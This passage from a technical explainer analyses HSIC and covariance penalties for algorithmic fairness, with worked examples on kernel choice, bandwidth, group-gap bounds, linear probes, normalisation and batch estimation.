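In a small example, two women ($s=0$) have scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and two men ($s=1$) have scores of 0.6 and 0.8. The deviations from the mean are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for the scores and −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for $s$. Their products are 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, which average 0.1. This is the covariance, and HSIC is its square, 0.01. Multiplying $p(1-p)=0.25$ by the gap of 0.4 between the group means gives the same covariance.

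The derivative of HSIC with respect to one person's score determines how the penalty changes that score in training. It equals $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z,S)\,(s_i-\bar s)/n$, where $\bar s$ is the average code. In the example this is 0.025 for each man and −0.025 for each woman, so the penalty pushes both men's scores down equally, although one is 0.6 and the other 0.8. The penalty shifts each group's scores together without changing the spread within the group, and it stops acting when the group means are equal. The gradients in each group add up to the same magnitude, so each member of a smaller group gets a larger one. If a group makes up 5% of the data, each member's gradient is 19 times as large as a majority member's.

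Linear HSIC also grows with the square of the scale of the scores. This matters when the penalty acts on logits, the unbounded scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Dividing every logit by 10 divides the penalty by 100 but leaves decisions at a cut-off of zero unchanged. A model can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming less confident, and only the prediction loss discourages this.

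### Equal means with unequal selection

Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so the covariance and linear HSIC are zero. Cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.3 both accept half of B, but the first accepts nobody from A and the second accepts everybody, so the cut-off determines which group has the higher acceptance rate.

The gaps cancel because of a general relation between means and selection rates. For a score between 0 and 1, the mean equals the selection rate averaged over all possible cut-offs $t$, so

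$$m_1 - m_0 = \int_0^1 \big[P(Z>t\mid S=1)-P(Z>t\mid S=0)\big]\,dt .$$

In the example, group B is 50 points behind at every cut-off between 0.1 and 0.5 and 50 points ahead at every cut-off between 0.5 and 0.9. Linear HSIC penalises only the net gap, which is zero. Shkabrii and colleagues also report ABCC, the area between the groups' cumulative score distributions. This metric averages the absolute gap across cut-offs and is 40 points here.

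When the net gap is zero, the gap at a particular cut-off can still be almost any size. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.495, while 98% of group B score 0.505 and the other 2% score 0.005. Both groups average 0.495, but 98% of B and nobody from A would pass the usual cut-off of 0.5.

A linear kernel on a continuous attribute can miss non-linear dependence, as it can with groups coded 1, 2 and 3. *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (2022) describes this problem for linear fairness constraints in general. A Gaussian kernel on an attribute such as age detects any difference in mean score between ages, even with a linear kernel on the score. Li and colleagues allow a linear kernel on the predictions with any kernel on the attribute.

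### A bound on the largest gap between groups

With three or more groups, HSIC combines several gaps into one number, and a user of the penalty may want to know how large any single gap could still be. Shkabrii and colleagues answer this for linear HSIC with one-hot coding. Let $m_g$ be the vector of average outputs in group $g$, and let $p_{(1)}\le p_{(2)}$ be the shares of the two smallest groups. Then

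$$\max_{g,g'}\|m_g-m_{g'}\| \le c_G\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}, \qquad c_G=\sqrt{\frac{(G-1)\big(p_{(1)}^{-2}+p_{(2)}^{-2}\big)+2\,p_{(1)}^{-1}p_{(2)}^{-1}}{G}} .$$

The proof starts from the covariance between the outputs and the 0/1 column for group $g$. This is $w_g = p_g(m_g-\bar m)$, where $p_g$ is the group's share and $\bar m$ is the overall average output. HSIC is the sum of the squared lengths $\|w_g\|^2$. Now choose any two groups $a$ and $b$, and let $t_a$ and $t_b$ be the lengths of their vectors. The average for group $a$ lies at a distance $t_a/p_a$ from $\bar m$, and likewise for $b$, so the triangle inequality gives

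$$\|m_a-m_b\| \le \frac{t_a}{p_a}+\frac{t_b}{p_b} .$$

It remains to find how large $t_a$ and $t_b$ can be for a given HSIC. Because $\bar m$ is the weighted average of the group averages, the vectors $w_g$ add up to zero. The other $G-2$ vectors must therefore offset $w_a+w_b$, which has a length of at least $|t_a-t_b|$. The squares of their lengths add up to at least $(t_a-t_b)^2/(G-2)$, the value for $G-2$ equal vectors. This gives

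$$\mathrm{HSIC} \ge t_a^2+t_b^2+\frac{(t_a-t_b)^2}{G-2} .$$

The values of $t_a$ and $t_b$ that satisfy this condition fill an ellipse. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the largest value of $t_a/p_a+t_b/p_b$ on this ellipse is $\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$ times the constant above, with $p_a$ and $p_b$ in place of the two smallest shares. This constant is largest when $a$ and $b$ are the two rarest groups, so the bound with $c_G$ holds for every pair.

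With two groups the bound is an equality, because there are no other groups to offset $w_a$ and $w_b$. This means $w_a=-w_b$, and $m_a$ and $m_b$ lie on opposite sides of $\bar m$. The constant simplifies to $1/(\sqrt2\,p(1-p))$. For the four people above, one-hot coding gives an HSIC of 0.02, with a square root of 0.141. Multiplying this by the constant, 2.83, gives 0.4, which equals the gap between the mean scores.

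The bound can still be exact with three groups. The earlier example had a 90% majority and two 5% minorities, one scoring a unit above the majority and the other a unit below. HSIC is 0.005 and the constant is 28.3, so the bound is 2.0, equal to the true gap. If both minorities score one unit above the majority, the bound is 3.1 but the true gap is 1.

The bound becomes looser when the group that is rare is not the one that differs. Suppose two large groups of equal size have mean scores 0.10 apart, and a third group's mean lies halfway between them. The largest gap is 0.10 whatever the size of the third group, but the bound grows quickly as that group shrinks:

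| Share of the third group | Constant $c_3$ | Bound on the largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33.3% | 4.2 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 17.3 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 82.5 | 2.89 |

HSIC is a single number that doesn't identify which groups differ, so the constant has to cover the case where the dependence comes mostly from the rarest group. The bound in the last row is useless for probabilities, which can't differ by more than 1.

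The group shares in the benchmark datasets give constants of about 2.9 for CelebA, 3.2 for Adult, 5.6 for UTKFace and 20.1 for COMPAS. The smallest of the four groups in COMPAS makes up 5% of the records. To guarantee that no two groups' mean scores differ by more than 0.05, linear HSIC would have to be at most about 0.00024 on Adult and about 0.000006 on COMPAS, which is 39 times lower.

### Mean outputs and decisions

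The lemma bounds the gap between mean outputs. Shkabrii and colleagues take these outputs to be logits, but demographic parity concerns decisions. Applying the lemma to the 0/1 decisions themselves would bound the gap in selection rates. But a decision is a step function of the score, and its slope is zero everywhere except at the cut-off. Gradient-based training therefore can't reduce the HSIC of decisions directly and has to use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate.

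*Fairness Constraints* (2015) uses covariance as an early surrogate for fairness. It takes the covariance between the sensitive attribute and each person's signed distance from the decision boundary, which is positive for people the classifier accepts and negative for the rest. Linear HSIC is the square of this covariance. For linear classifiers the covariance is a convex function of the model's weights, so limiting it keeps training tractable. The paper also covers the reverse problem, maximising fairness subject to a limit on lost accuracy, for cases in which a firm can plead business necessity.

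Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) concluded in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that many surrogates of this kind are unsatisfactory, because a model can satisfy the surrogate constraint and still be "surprisingly unfair". A model can also have a nonzero covariance and no selection gap. For the four people above, the covariance is 0.1 whatever the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, both men and neither woman pass, so the selection gap is 100 points. With a cut-off of 0.1, everyone passes and the gap is zero.

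Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact expression for the mismatch. Let $d$ be a person's signed distance from the boundary and $\phi(d)$ the surrogate for the 0/1 decision. The true selection gap minus the surrogate gap equals the difference between the groups' average values of

$$\mathbf 1[d>0]-\phi(d) ,$$

where $\mathbf 1[d>0]$ is 1 for an accepted person and 0 otherwise. With covariance, $\phi(d)=d$, and this error has no limit. People far from the boundary can therefore dominate the surrogate.

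Suppose nine people in group A have a distance of −1 and one has a distance of 9, while nine people in group B have a distance of 1 and one has a distance of −9. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero, but the classifier accepts 10% of A and 90% of B. Converting the distances into probabilities with the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-d})$ gives averages of 0.34 and 0.66, so the covariance is nonzero. Yao and colleagues found on three real datasets that points far from the boundary harm the fairness and stability of unbounded surrogates. They proposed a surrogate based on the sigmoid. Their analysis also favours datasets with groups of similar size.

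Linear HSIC is therefore a safer penalty on probabilities than on logits, but it has the same weakness as any comparison of means, as the example with scores of 0.495 and 0.505 shows.

### Linear probes of a representation

Linear HSIC gives a stronger guarantee when it acts on a network's internal representation, the vector of features that the network computes before its last layer. To test whether a representation reveals the sensitive attribute, researchers train a probe, a separate model that tries to predict the attribute from it. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the following conditions are equivalent when the attribute has one-hot coding:

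- every feature has zero covariance with every group's column;
- every group has the same mean feature vector;
- no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The best constant prediction under cross-entropy gives each group a probability equal to its share of the data.

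If all groups have the same mean feature vector, a linear probe can't predict group membership better than a constant guess under a convex loss. Because the loss is convex, replacing the probe's predictions within each group by their average can't increase the expected loss. That average is the probe's prediction at the group's mean feature vector, since the probe is linear. The means are equal, so this prediction is the same for every group, and guessing it for everyone does at least as well as the probe.

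The converse follows from the slope of the cross-entropy loss. Start a probe at the constant guess, with all its weights at zero. If $X$ is the feature vector, $S_g$ the 0/1 column for group $g$ and $p_g$ the group's share, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights for group $g$ is

$$E[(p_g-S_g)X] = -\mathrm{Cov}(X,S_g) .$$

If any covariance between the representation and the one-hot attribute is nonzero, a small step in its direction lowers a linear probe's loss below that of the constant guess. Linear HSIC between the two is the squared length of the loss gradient at the constant guess. When it is zero, no linear probe can beat that guess.

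It also follows that any linear last layer on such a representation gives every group the same mean output. *LEACE* calls this "statistical parity", a term that other authors use for demographic parity, but equal mean outputs don't guarantee equal selection rates. The LEACE method makes all the covariances zero without retraining the network. It makes the smallest mean squared change to the features that achieves this, which for two groups means removing a single direction from the representation.

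He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe several limits of this guarantee. It doesn't cover non-linear probes or ranking measures such as AUC. The feature in the earlier example, with the values 0.495, 0.505 and 0.005, has the same mean in each group, yet a cut-off at 0.5 identifies the group of 99% of people if the groups are equal in size. A logistic regression fitted to the same data would give everyone the same probability. He and colleagues note that a fitted linear probe then has an AUC of 0.5 by construction, so its failure is no evidence that the attribute is hidden. The guarantee also applies only to the data on which the covariance is zero, not to new records.

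In practice, non-linear probes can predict a sensitive attribute much more accurately than linear probes. Shkabrii and colleagues used HSIC to make representations built from the features of CLIP, a pretrained image model, less dependent on sex. Linear probes then predicted sex with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Small neural networks reached 89% to 97% on the same representations.

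Zero covariance can also coexist with linear dependence among people who have the same label. In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners. Suppose that, for both sexes, high earners have the mean representation $r_1$ and low earners have $r_0$. The overall mean is $r_0+0.31(r_1-r_0)$ for men and $r_0+0.11(r_1-r_0)$ for women. These differ by $0.20(r_1-r_0)$, so zero covariance with sex requires $r_1=r_0$, and no linear probe could then predict income. If a representation has zero covariance with sex but still supports linear prediction of income, its mean must therefore differ by sex within at least one income class.

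He and colleagues prove this for any yes-or-no task associated with a two-group attribute. They also applied the *LEACE* edit to four image models and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. In every model, the erased attribute remained detectable among images with the same task label. The usual test, which ignores the label, understated how detectable the attribute was, especially when the task and attribute were more strongly associated.

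### A current covariance penalty

*FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) uses a penalty of this form to train networks that recommend one of several treatments, such as drugs or marketing emails, to each person. The network has one output fewer than there are treatments. For a 0/1 attribute, the penalty is the average squared covariance between the outputs and the attribute, which is linear HSIC divided by the number of outputs. The paper combines this penalty with an adversary, a second model that tries to predict the attribute from the main network's last hidden layer while the main network trains to make it fail. The paper adds the covariance term because adversarial training can be unstable.

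They measured unfairness in the recommendations as half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' rates of receiving each treatment. They ran ablation tests on data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers and a stroke trial with 19,435 patients. On both datasets, either component alone reduced the disparity compared with a network that had neither, and using both reduced it most. The full method lowered the average outcome by less than 1%. The covariance penalty narrowed gaps in decisions, although it guarantees only a smaller gap in mean outputs.

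On the email data, the attribute was whether a customer had bought women's merchandise in the previous year. With the adversary's weight fixed, the disparity fell steadily as the covariance weight rose from 0.01 to 10. It dropped below 0.05 at a weight of 2 and reached about 0.02 at a weight of 10, but the loss in average outcome became more pronounced above 2. The adversary's weight had a less predictable effect, since the disparity was lowest at a weight of 0.05 and generally rose at higher weights.

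Chen and colleagues also prove that, at its optimum, the adversarial component alone makes recommendations independent of the attribute. The proof assumes an adversary that can learn any pattern, but the one in their experiments is a linear classifier. *LEACE* shows that such an adversary can do no better than a constant guess once the groups' mean hidden features are equal. Both fairness components in these experiments therefore acted on differences in means, one in the hidden layer and the other in the outputs.

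## What kernel and bandwidth do to the penalty, by calculation

A Gaussian kernel on the predictions is characteristic at every bandwidth σ, so Gaussian HSIC is positive even for group differences where linear HSIC is zero. Its size depends strongly on σ, as two small cases show. In both, the two groups are equally large and the attribute has a linear kernel on the codes 0 and 1, so HSIC is one sixteenth of the squared MMD between the groups' predictions.

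In the equal-means case from earlier, everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9. In the separated case, everyone in group A scores 0.3 and everyone in group B scores 0.7. In both cases, the absolute gap in selection rates averages 40 percentage points over all cut-offs from 0 to 1.

At σ = 0.2, two equal scores have a similarity of 1, scores 0.4 apart have $e^{-2}$ or 0.135, and scores 0.8 apart have $e^{-8}$ or 0.0003. In the equal-means case the average similarity is 1 within A, 0.5002 within B and 0.135 between them. The squared MMD is $1 + 0.5002 - 2\times0.1353 = 1.2295$, and HSIC is 0.0768. In the separated case the squared MMD is $1 + 1 - 2\times0.1353 = 1.7293$, and HSIC is 0.108. Wider kernels give very different results:

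| Bandwidth σ | HSIC, equal means | HSIC, separated | Equal means as a share of separated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.0768 | 0.108 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.00105 | 0.0096 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.00000012 | 0.0001 | 0.12% |

Both columns shrink as the kernel widens, but the equal-means column shrinks much faster. Raising the penalty weight can't fix this difference. Going from σ = 1 to σ = 10 divides the separated penalty by 96. A weight 96 times larger restores that penalty but leaves the equal-means penalty about 90 times weaker than it was at σ = 1.

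### Why a wide Gaussian kernel is nearly linear

When σ is large compared with the distances between scores, the exponential is close to the first few terms of its series:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = 1 - \frac{(a-b)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{(a-b)^4}{8\sigma^4} - \dots$$

The squared MMD adds the average of this within A and within B and subtracts twice the average between them. The constant drops out, because $1+1-2=0$. For the squared term, let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the groups' means and $V_A$ and $V_B$ their variances. Two independent draws from A have an average squared difference of $2V_A$, two from B have $2V_B$, and one from each have $V_A+V_B+(m_A-m_B)^2$. The variances cancel, which leaves

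$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{(m_A-m_B)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is the linear kernel's squared MMD divided by σ². In the separated case at σ = 10, it is $0.16/100 = 0.0016$, and a sixteenth of that is 0.0001, the value in the table.

If the means are equal, this term is zero and the leading term is the fourth-power one, $\tfrac34(V_A-V_B)^2/\sigma^4$. The variances in the equal-means case are 0 and 0.16, so at σ = 10 the squared MMD is 0.00000192 and HSIC is 0.00000012. If the variances are equal too, the leading term comes from the third moments and falls as $1/\sigma^6$, and so on for higher moments. In the earlier example where a cut-off at 0.8 selected one man in eight and no women, the groups had the same mean, variance and third moment. Their squared MMD is 0.148 at σ = 0.2 and about 0.000004 at σ = 1. The kernel is still characteristic at σ = 1, but a penalty that small has no practical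 effect on training.

Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, proves the general version for any finite dataset. As the bandwidth grows, the centred matrix of Gaussian similarities approaches the centred linear one divided by σ². The relative error is of order $(\rho/\sigma)^2$, where σ is in units of the median distance between records and ρ is the largest distance divided by the median. The kernel therefore becomes nearly linear once the bandwidth exceeds the largest distance in the data. On 30 public datasets with ρ between 1.15 and about 1,800, the error began to shrink as $1/\sigma^2$ at a bandwidth close to ρ wherever numerical precision allowed a test.

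Probabilities never differ by more than 1, so a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 on probabilities is already close to linear. Logits can differ by any amount, and a few extreme ones increase the σ at which the kernel becomes nearly linear.

The choice of kernel can matter more for a penalty than for a measurement, because training removes whatever the penalty measures. After linear HSIC has equalised the means, the remaining differences are exactly those on which the linear and Gaussian kernels disagree. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) reports that the two kernels gave similar results in most experiments, but it used a normalised version of HSIC, with σ set to a fraction of the median distance, to compare networks that had not been trained to hide anything.

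### How strongly the penalty pulls groups together

Gradient-based training responds to the slope of the penalty, not its value. Suppose everyone in one group has the same score, everyone in the other group has a score $d$ away, and the groups are equally large. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac18\left(1-e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{HSIC}}{\partial d} = \frac{d}{8\sigma^2}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

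For a given bandwidth, the slope is greatest when the groups are exactly one bandwidth apart, $d=\sigma$. At a distance of four bandwidths it is only 0.2% of that peak. If one instead holds the distance constant and varies the bandwidth, the slope is greatest at $\sigma = d/\sqrt2$, because widening the kernel also shrinks the whole penalty. For groups 0.4 apart:

| Bandwidth σ | HSIC | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
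| 0.05 | 0.125 | less than $10^{-12}$ |
| 0.2 | 0.108 | 0.169 |
| 0.283 | 0.079 | 0.230 |
| 0.4 | 0.049 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.0096 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

The top row is dangerous because at σ = 0.05 the penalty is at its maximum, yet its slope is practically zero. The groups are eight bandwidths apart, so their similarity is already zero to 13 decimal places, and moving them slightly closer doesn't change it. The penalty would add a large constant to the training objective and do nothing to reduce the disparity. By contrast, the slope of linear HSIC is $d/8$, here 0.05, and keeps growing with the distance.

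Real groups have some spread, which softens the problem. If both groups' scores are normal with standard deviation τ, the squared MMD is

$$\frac{2\sigma}{w}\left(1-e^{-d^2/2w^2}\right), \qquad w=\sqrt{\sigma^2+2\tau^2},$$

so the spread widens the kernel's reach from σ to $w$. With τ = 0.1 and means 0.4 apart, the slope of HSIC at σ = 0.05 is 0.021. That is no longer zero, but it is still more than eight times smaller than the 0.179 at σ = 0.2.

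A bandwidth can therefore be too wide for the penalty to detect differences between distributions with equal means, or too narrow for it to close large gaps. In these examples, which use scores between 0 and 1, a bandwidth of a few tenths avoids both problems.

### The median heuristic

The most common way to choose σ is the median heuristic, which bases it on the median distance between pairs of records. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) explain the reasoning in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*. A Gaussian kernel depends only on the ratio of distance to bandwidth. As σ goes to zero, the similarity matrix becomes the identity, with every record similar only to itself. As σ grows without limit, every entry becomes 1. Both extremes lose all the information in the data, so a bandwidth in the middle of the observed distances is a sensible compromise. Garreau and colleagues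 set σ to the square root of half the median squared distance. Other authors omit the half, which makes the bandwidth 1.41 times wider and, in the nearly linear range, halves the penalty.

Most of the evidence for the median rule comes from two-sample tests, which use MMD to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) compared six bandwidths over 500 repetitions in its appendix. The median was broadly competitive with the best fixed bandwidth, while the narrowest (0.1) and widest (10) noticeably reduced the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. Garreau and colleagues compared the median with the bandwidth that maximises power. The two were almost identical when two normal distributions had clearly different means. When the distributions differed only in variance, the median was too wide, but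 the test lost little power in several of these settings.

The variance result is more relevant to fairness, since a Gaussian kernel is useful mainly when groups differ in something other than the mean. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) states that, in general, the median heuristic fails when the groups differ on a different scale from the data's overall variation. Suppose a third of the women score 0.1, a third 0.5 and a third 0.9. The men have the same scores, except that their middle third splits evenly between 0.46 and 0.54. A cut-off at 0.52 selects 33% of the women and 50% of the men. The median distance between two people is 0.4, so the heuristic gives σ = 0.28, and the squared MMD is 0.00003. With σ = 0.04 it would be 0.039, about 1,200 times larger.

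The heuristic can also choose a bandwidth that is too narrow. Garreau and colleagues show that when groups lie far apart, the median typically reflects the distances within groups. Pairs from different groups are never the majority in a large sample, and they become scarcer as the groups become more unequal in size. Suppose 90% of people have scores clustered around 0.3 and 10% around 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each cluster. Only 18% of pairs come from different groups, so the median distance is 0.024 and σ is about 0.02. The gap between the groups is about twenty times σ, which makes the penalty's slope effectively zero. This is an extreme case, but it means the heuristic works worst when the disparity is largest.

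For yes-or-no predictions, the median may not give a usable bandwidth. If a model accepts 25% of people, 62.5% of pairs have identical predictions, so the median distance is zero and the kernel would require dividing by zero.

During training, a model can shrink Gaussian HSIC with a fixed σ by compressing all its scores, as it can with linear HSIC. Resetting σ to the median distance between scores in every batch prevents this, because the bandwidth shrinks along with the scores. But the penalty then uses a slightly different kernel at each step, and it becomes unstable as the predictions approach a constant, because the bandwidth approaches zero.

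Choosing the σ that maximises HSIC would be a mistake for a penalty, although an early heuristic for two-sample tests chose σ by maximising MMD. In the table of slopes, HSIC is largest at σ = 0.05, where the slope vanishes.

Combining several bandwidths is safer than using one. Schrab (2025), in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*, stresses how much the bandwidth affects estimates of HSIC and presents adaptive estimators that combine several estimates. For a penalty, one can add Gaussian kernels of different widths. The sum is also a kernel, and its HSIC equals the sum of the separate HSICs. With bandwidths of 0.04 and 0.28 together, the wider kernel supplies a slope of 0.23 for groups 0.4 apart, and the narrower one detects the split in the men's middle third.

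Representations with many features need a wider kernel, because distances grow with the number of features. If a representation has 512 independent features with variance 1, the squared distance between two people averages 1,024. A Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives them a similarity of about $e^{-512}$, or $10^{-222}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. Shkabrii and colleagues avoid this by dividing the squared distance by the number of features as well as by $2\sigma^2$. The similarity at σ = 1 is then about $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Similarly, *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) found that the power of a kernel test for a difference in means doesn't depend on the bandwidth once the bandwidth is at least of the order of the square root of the number of dimensions, and that narrower kernels typically do worse. The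 median heuristic gives a bandwidth of that order.

### Kernels on the attribute

One-hot coding of groups leaves no bandwidth to choose on the attribute's side. A Gaussian kernel on age adds one, θ.

This example uses a linear kernel on the predictions and equal numbers of people aged 30, 50 and 70, whose average predictions are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. A linear kernel on age gives an HSIC of zero, because the average prediction rises and then falls by the same amount. A Gaussian kernel on age gives 0.0007 with θ = 20 years and 0.003 with θ = 2 years. The second value is the same as for one-hot coding of the three ages, because at that bandwidth the ages are all equally dissimilar. In real data, with people of every age, a kernel this narrow would compare each person with very few others, making the estimate noisy. A bandwidth of 10 to 20 years suits disparities that change gradually over a lifetime.

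To handle several attributes, one can multiply their kernels. The product of one-hot kernels for sex and race is 1 if two people share both and 0 otherwise, which is the same as one-hot coding the combinations. A sex kernel multiplied by a Gaussian age kernel compares people of the same sex and similar age without dividing age into bands. Shkabrii and colleagues cross sex with two age bands on COMPAS, which gives groups of 58.8%, 21.7%, 14.6% and 5.0% of the records.

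A product kernel changes how much each attribute counts in the penalty. With four equally common combinations of sex and race, suppose a model accepts all women and no men. HSIC is 0.125 with one-hot sex and 0.0625 with the product kernel. The earlier model that accepts only white women and Black men also gets 0.0625 with the product kernel. Adding the sex kernel, the race kernel and their product gives 0.1875 for the model that accepts all women and 0.0625 for the earlier model. A weight on the product term sets how much disparities between combinations count relative to disparities between the sexes or races as a whole.

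### The objection to plain HSIC and normalised versions

Li and colleagues object to tuning the attribute kernel's bandwidth to reduce the training objective. The bandwidth appears only in the penalty, so tuning it can lower the penalty without changing any predictions, which leaves the unfairness the same.

With two groups coded 0 and 1, a Gaussian attribute kernel multiplies HSIC by $2(1-e^{-1/(2\theta^2)})$. This factor is 1.73 at θ = 0.5 and 0.01 at θ = 10, so widening the kernel from 0.5 to 10 has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight by 173. Li and colleagues kept θ at 0.5 in their experiments on crime and income data, which prevents this weakening, but the choice of 0.5 is still arbitrary. The same objection applies to σ when the kernel on the predictions is Gaussian, as the first table shows.

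Their reply is to normalise. Covariance depends on the units of both variables and correlation does not, because correlation divides out each variable's own spread. The normalised cross-covariance operator, NOCCO, does the same in feature space. It multiplies the cross-covariance on each side by the inverse square root of that variable's own covariance. In terms of the centred kernel matrices $\tilde{\mathbf K}$ for the predictions and $\tilde{\mathbf L}$ for the attribute, the penalty is

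$$\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf R_Z\mathbf R_S), \qquad \mathbf R_Z=\tilde{\mathbf K}(\tilde{\mathbf K}+n\epsilon\mathbf I)^{-1}, \quad \mathbf R_S=\tilde{\mathbf L}(\tilde{\mathbf L}+n\epsilon\mathbf I)^{-1}.$$

An eigenvalue of $\tilde{\mathbf K}$ measures how much the predictions vary along one direction in feature space. Normalisation turns each eigenvalue λ into $\lambda/(\lambda+n\epsilon)$, which is close to 1 for any λ much larger than $n\epsilon$. Rescaling the kernel makes little difference when the eigenvalues are that large.

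The small constant ε keeps the inverse stable, but if it is too small, the penalty barely responds to the predictions. If all $n$ predictions differ, a Gaussian kernel matrix has no zero eigenvalues apart from the one that centring creates. Normalising with ε = 0 turns every other eigenvalue into exactly 1. The penalty is then one less than the number of groups whatever the predictions are, so its slope is zero, as with a bandwidth that is far too narrow. Normalisation therefore replaces part of the problem of choosing a bandwidth with the problem of choosing ε. Shkabrii and colleagues use NOCCO in training, with a Gaussian kernel on the representation and a linear one on the one-hot groups.

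NOCCO rules out an exact solution for the model's weights. To allow one, Li and colleagues normalised only the attribute's side and kept a linear kernel on the predictions. Let $f$ be the prediction, $\psi$ the attribute's feature vector, $c=\mathrm{Cov}(\psi(S),f)$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of $\psi(S)$. Plain HSIC is $c^\top c$, and the partly normalised penalty is $c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c$.

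This has a simple meaning. Suppose one tries to predict $f$ from the attribute alone, using a weighted sum of the attribute's features with weights $w$ and a free constant. The average squared error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) - 2w^\top c + w^\top\Sigma w .$$

The residual variance is smallest at $w=\Sigma^{-1}c$, where it equals $\mathrm{Var}(f)-c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c$. The penalty, $c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c$, is therefore the variance in the predictions that the attribute explains, and dividing it by $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ gives the share explained. In the earlier example, two women have scores of 0.2 and 0.4 and two men have scores of 0.6 and 0.8. The covariance between score and sex is 0.1 and the variance of sex is 0.25, so the explained variance is $0.1^2/0.25=0.04$. The scores have a variance of 0.05, so sex explains 80% of it.

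The bandwidth θ drops out if the attribute kernel is universal, as a Gaussian kernel is. The weighted sums of features can then approximate any reasonable function of the attribute. The best one is always the average prediction at each value of the attribute, however wide the kernel. In the age example, the average predictions of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.0089. With ε = $10^{-6}$, the value that Li and colleagues used in a simulation, the two penalties compare as follows:

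| Bandwidth θ on age | Plain HSIC | Partly normalised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 0.0030 | 0.0089 |
| 20 years | 0.0007 | 0.0089 |
| 100 years | 0.000002 | 0.0089 |
| 1,000 years | 0.0000000002 | 0.0002 |

The invariance holds for any reasonable bandwidth. It fails in the last row because the relevant eigenvalue has fallen below ε, so a procedure that can widen the kernel without limit could still avoid the penalty.

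The partly normalised penalty measures the amount of variance that sex explains, so it still depends on the scale of the predictions. Dividing all four people's scores by ten reduces the explained variance from 0.04 to 0.0004, although sex still explains 80% of the variance. Using the share of variance explained would remove this dependence, but the penalty would no longer be quadratic in the model's weights, and the exact solution would be lost. Like linear HSIC, the partly normalised penalty is zero in the equal-means case.

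## Estimating the criterion from training batches

The formulas so far average over a whole population, but training code works on one batch of records at a time and has to estimate HSIC from that batch. The estimate is noisy, and in its usual form it is also too high when the predictions are already close to independent of the attribute.

### The sample formula

Let $\mathbf K$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between the predictions for the $n$ people in a batch, and let $\mathbf L$ be the matching matrix for the attribute. The usual estimator is

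$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{KHLH}), \qquad \mathbf H = \mathbf I - \frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of $n$ ones. Multiplying a matrix by $\mathbf H$ on the left subtracts each column's average from that column, and multiplying on the right does the same for rows. $\mathbf{HLH}$ is therefore the centred kernel matrix. For the two women and two men of the earlier example, its entries are 0.25 for two people of the same sex and −0.25 for a woman and a man.

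The trace of a product of two symmetric matrices equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, so the estimate is an average, over all $n^2$ ordered pairs of people, of the prediction kernel times the centred attribute kernel. Computing it this way avoids multiplying large matrices.

Li and colleagues divide by $n^2$, as here. Gretton and colleagues, who introduced the criterion, and Shkabrii and colleagues divide by $(n-1)^2$, which makes the estimate 78% larger for a batch of four people but only 1.6% larger for a batch of 128, so the choice hardly matters in training.

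### One training step

With one-hot groups, one step of training looks like this:

```
draw a batch of n records: inputs x, labels y, one-hot groups S
z     = model(x)
K     = kernel matrix of z                     # n × n
L     = S × transpose(S)                       # 1 if same group, else 0
Lc    = L - row means - column means + overall mean
hsic  = sum of all entries of (K * Lc) / n²    # * multiplies entry by entry
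total = prediction_loss(z, y) + eta * hsic
move the model's weights one step down the gradient of total
```

The centred matrix `Lc` does not depend on the model's outputs, so the gradient of the penalty reaches the weights only through `K`. If everyone in a batch belongs to the same group, `Lc` is zero and so is the penalty, whatever the predictions are. If a group makes up 5% of the data, about 19% of batches of 32 contain nobody from that group.

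Shkabrii and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that fairness penalties worked better on a classifier that had already learned its task. They therefore trained on the prediction loss alone for the first 50 steps, then added the penalty.

### Independent data still give a positive value

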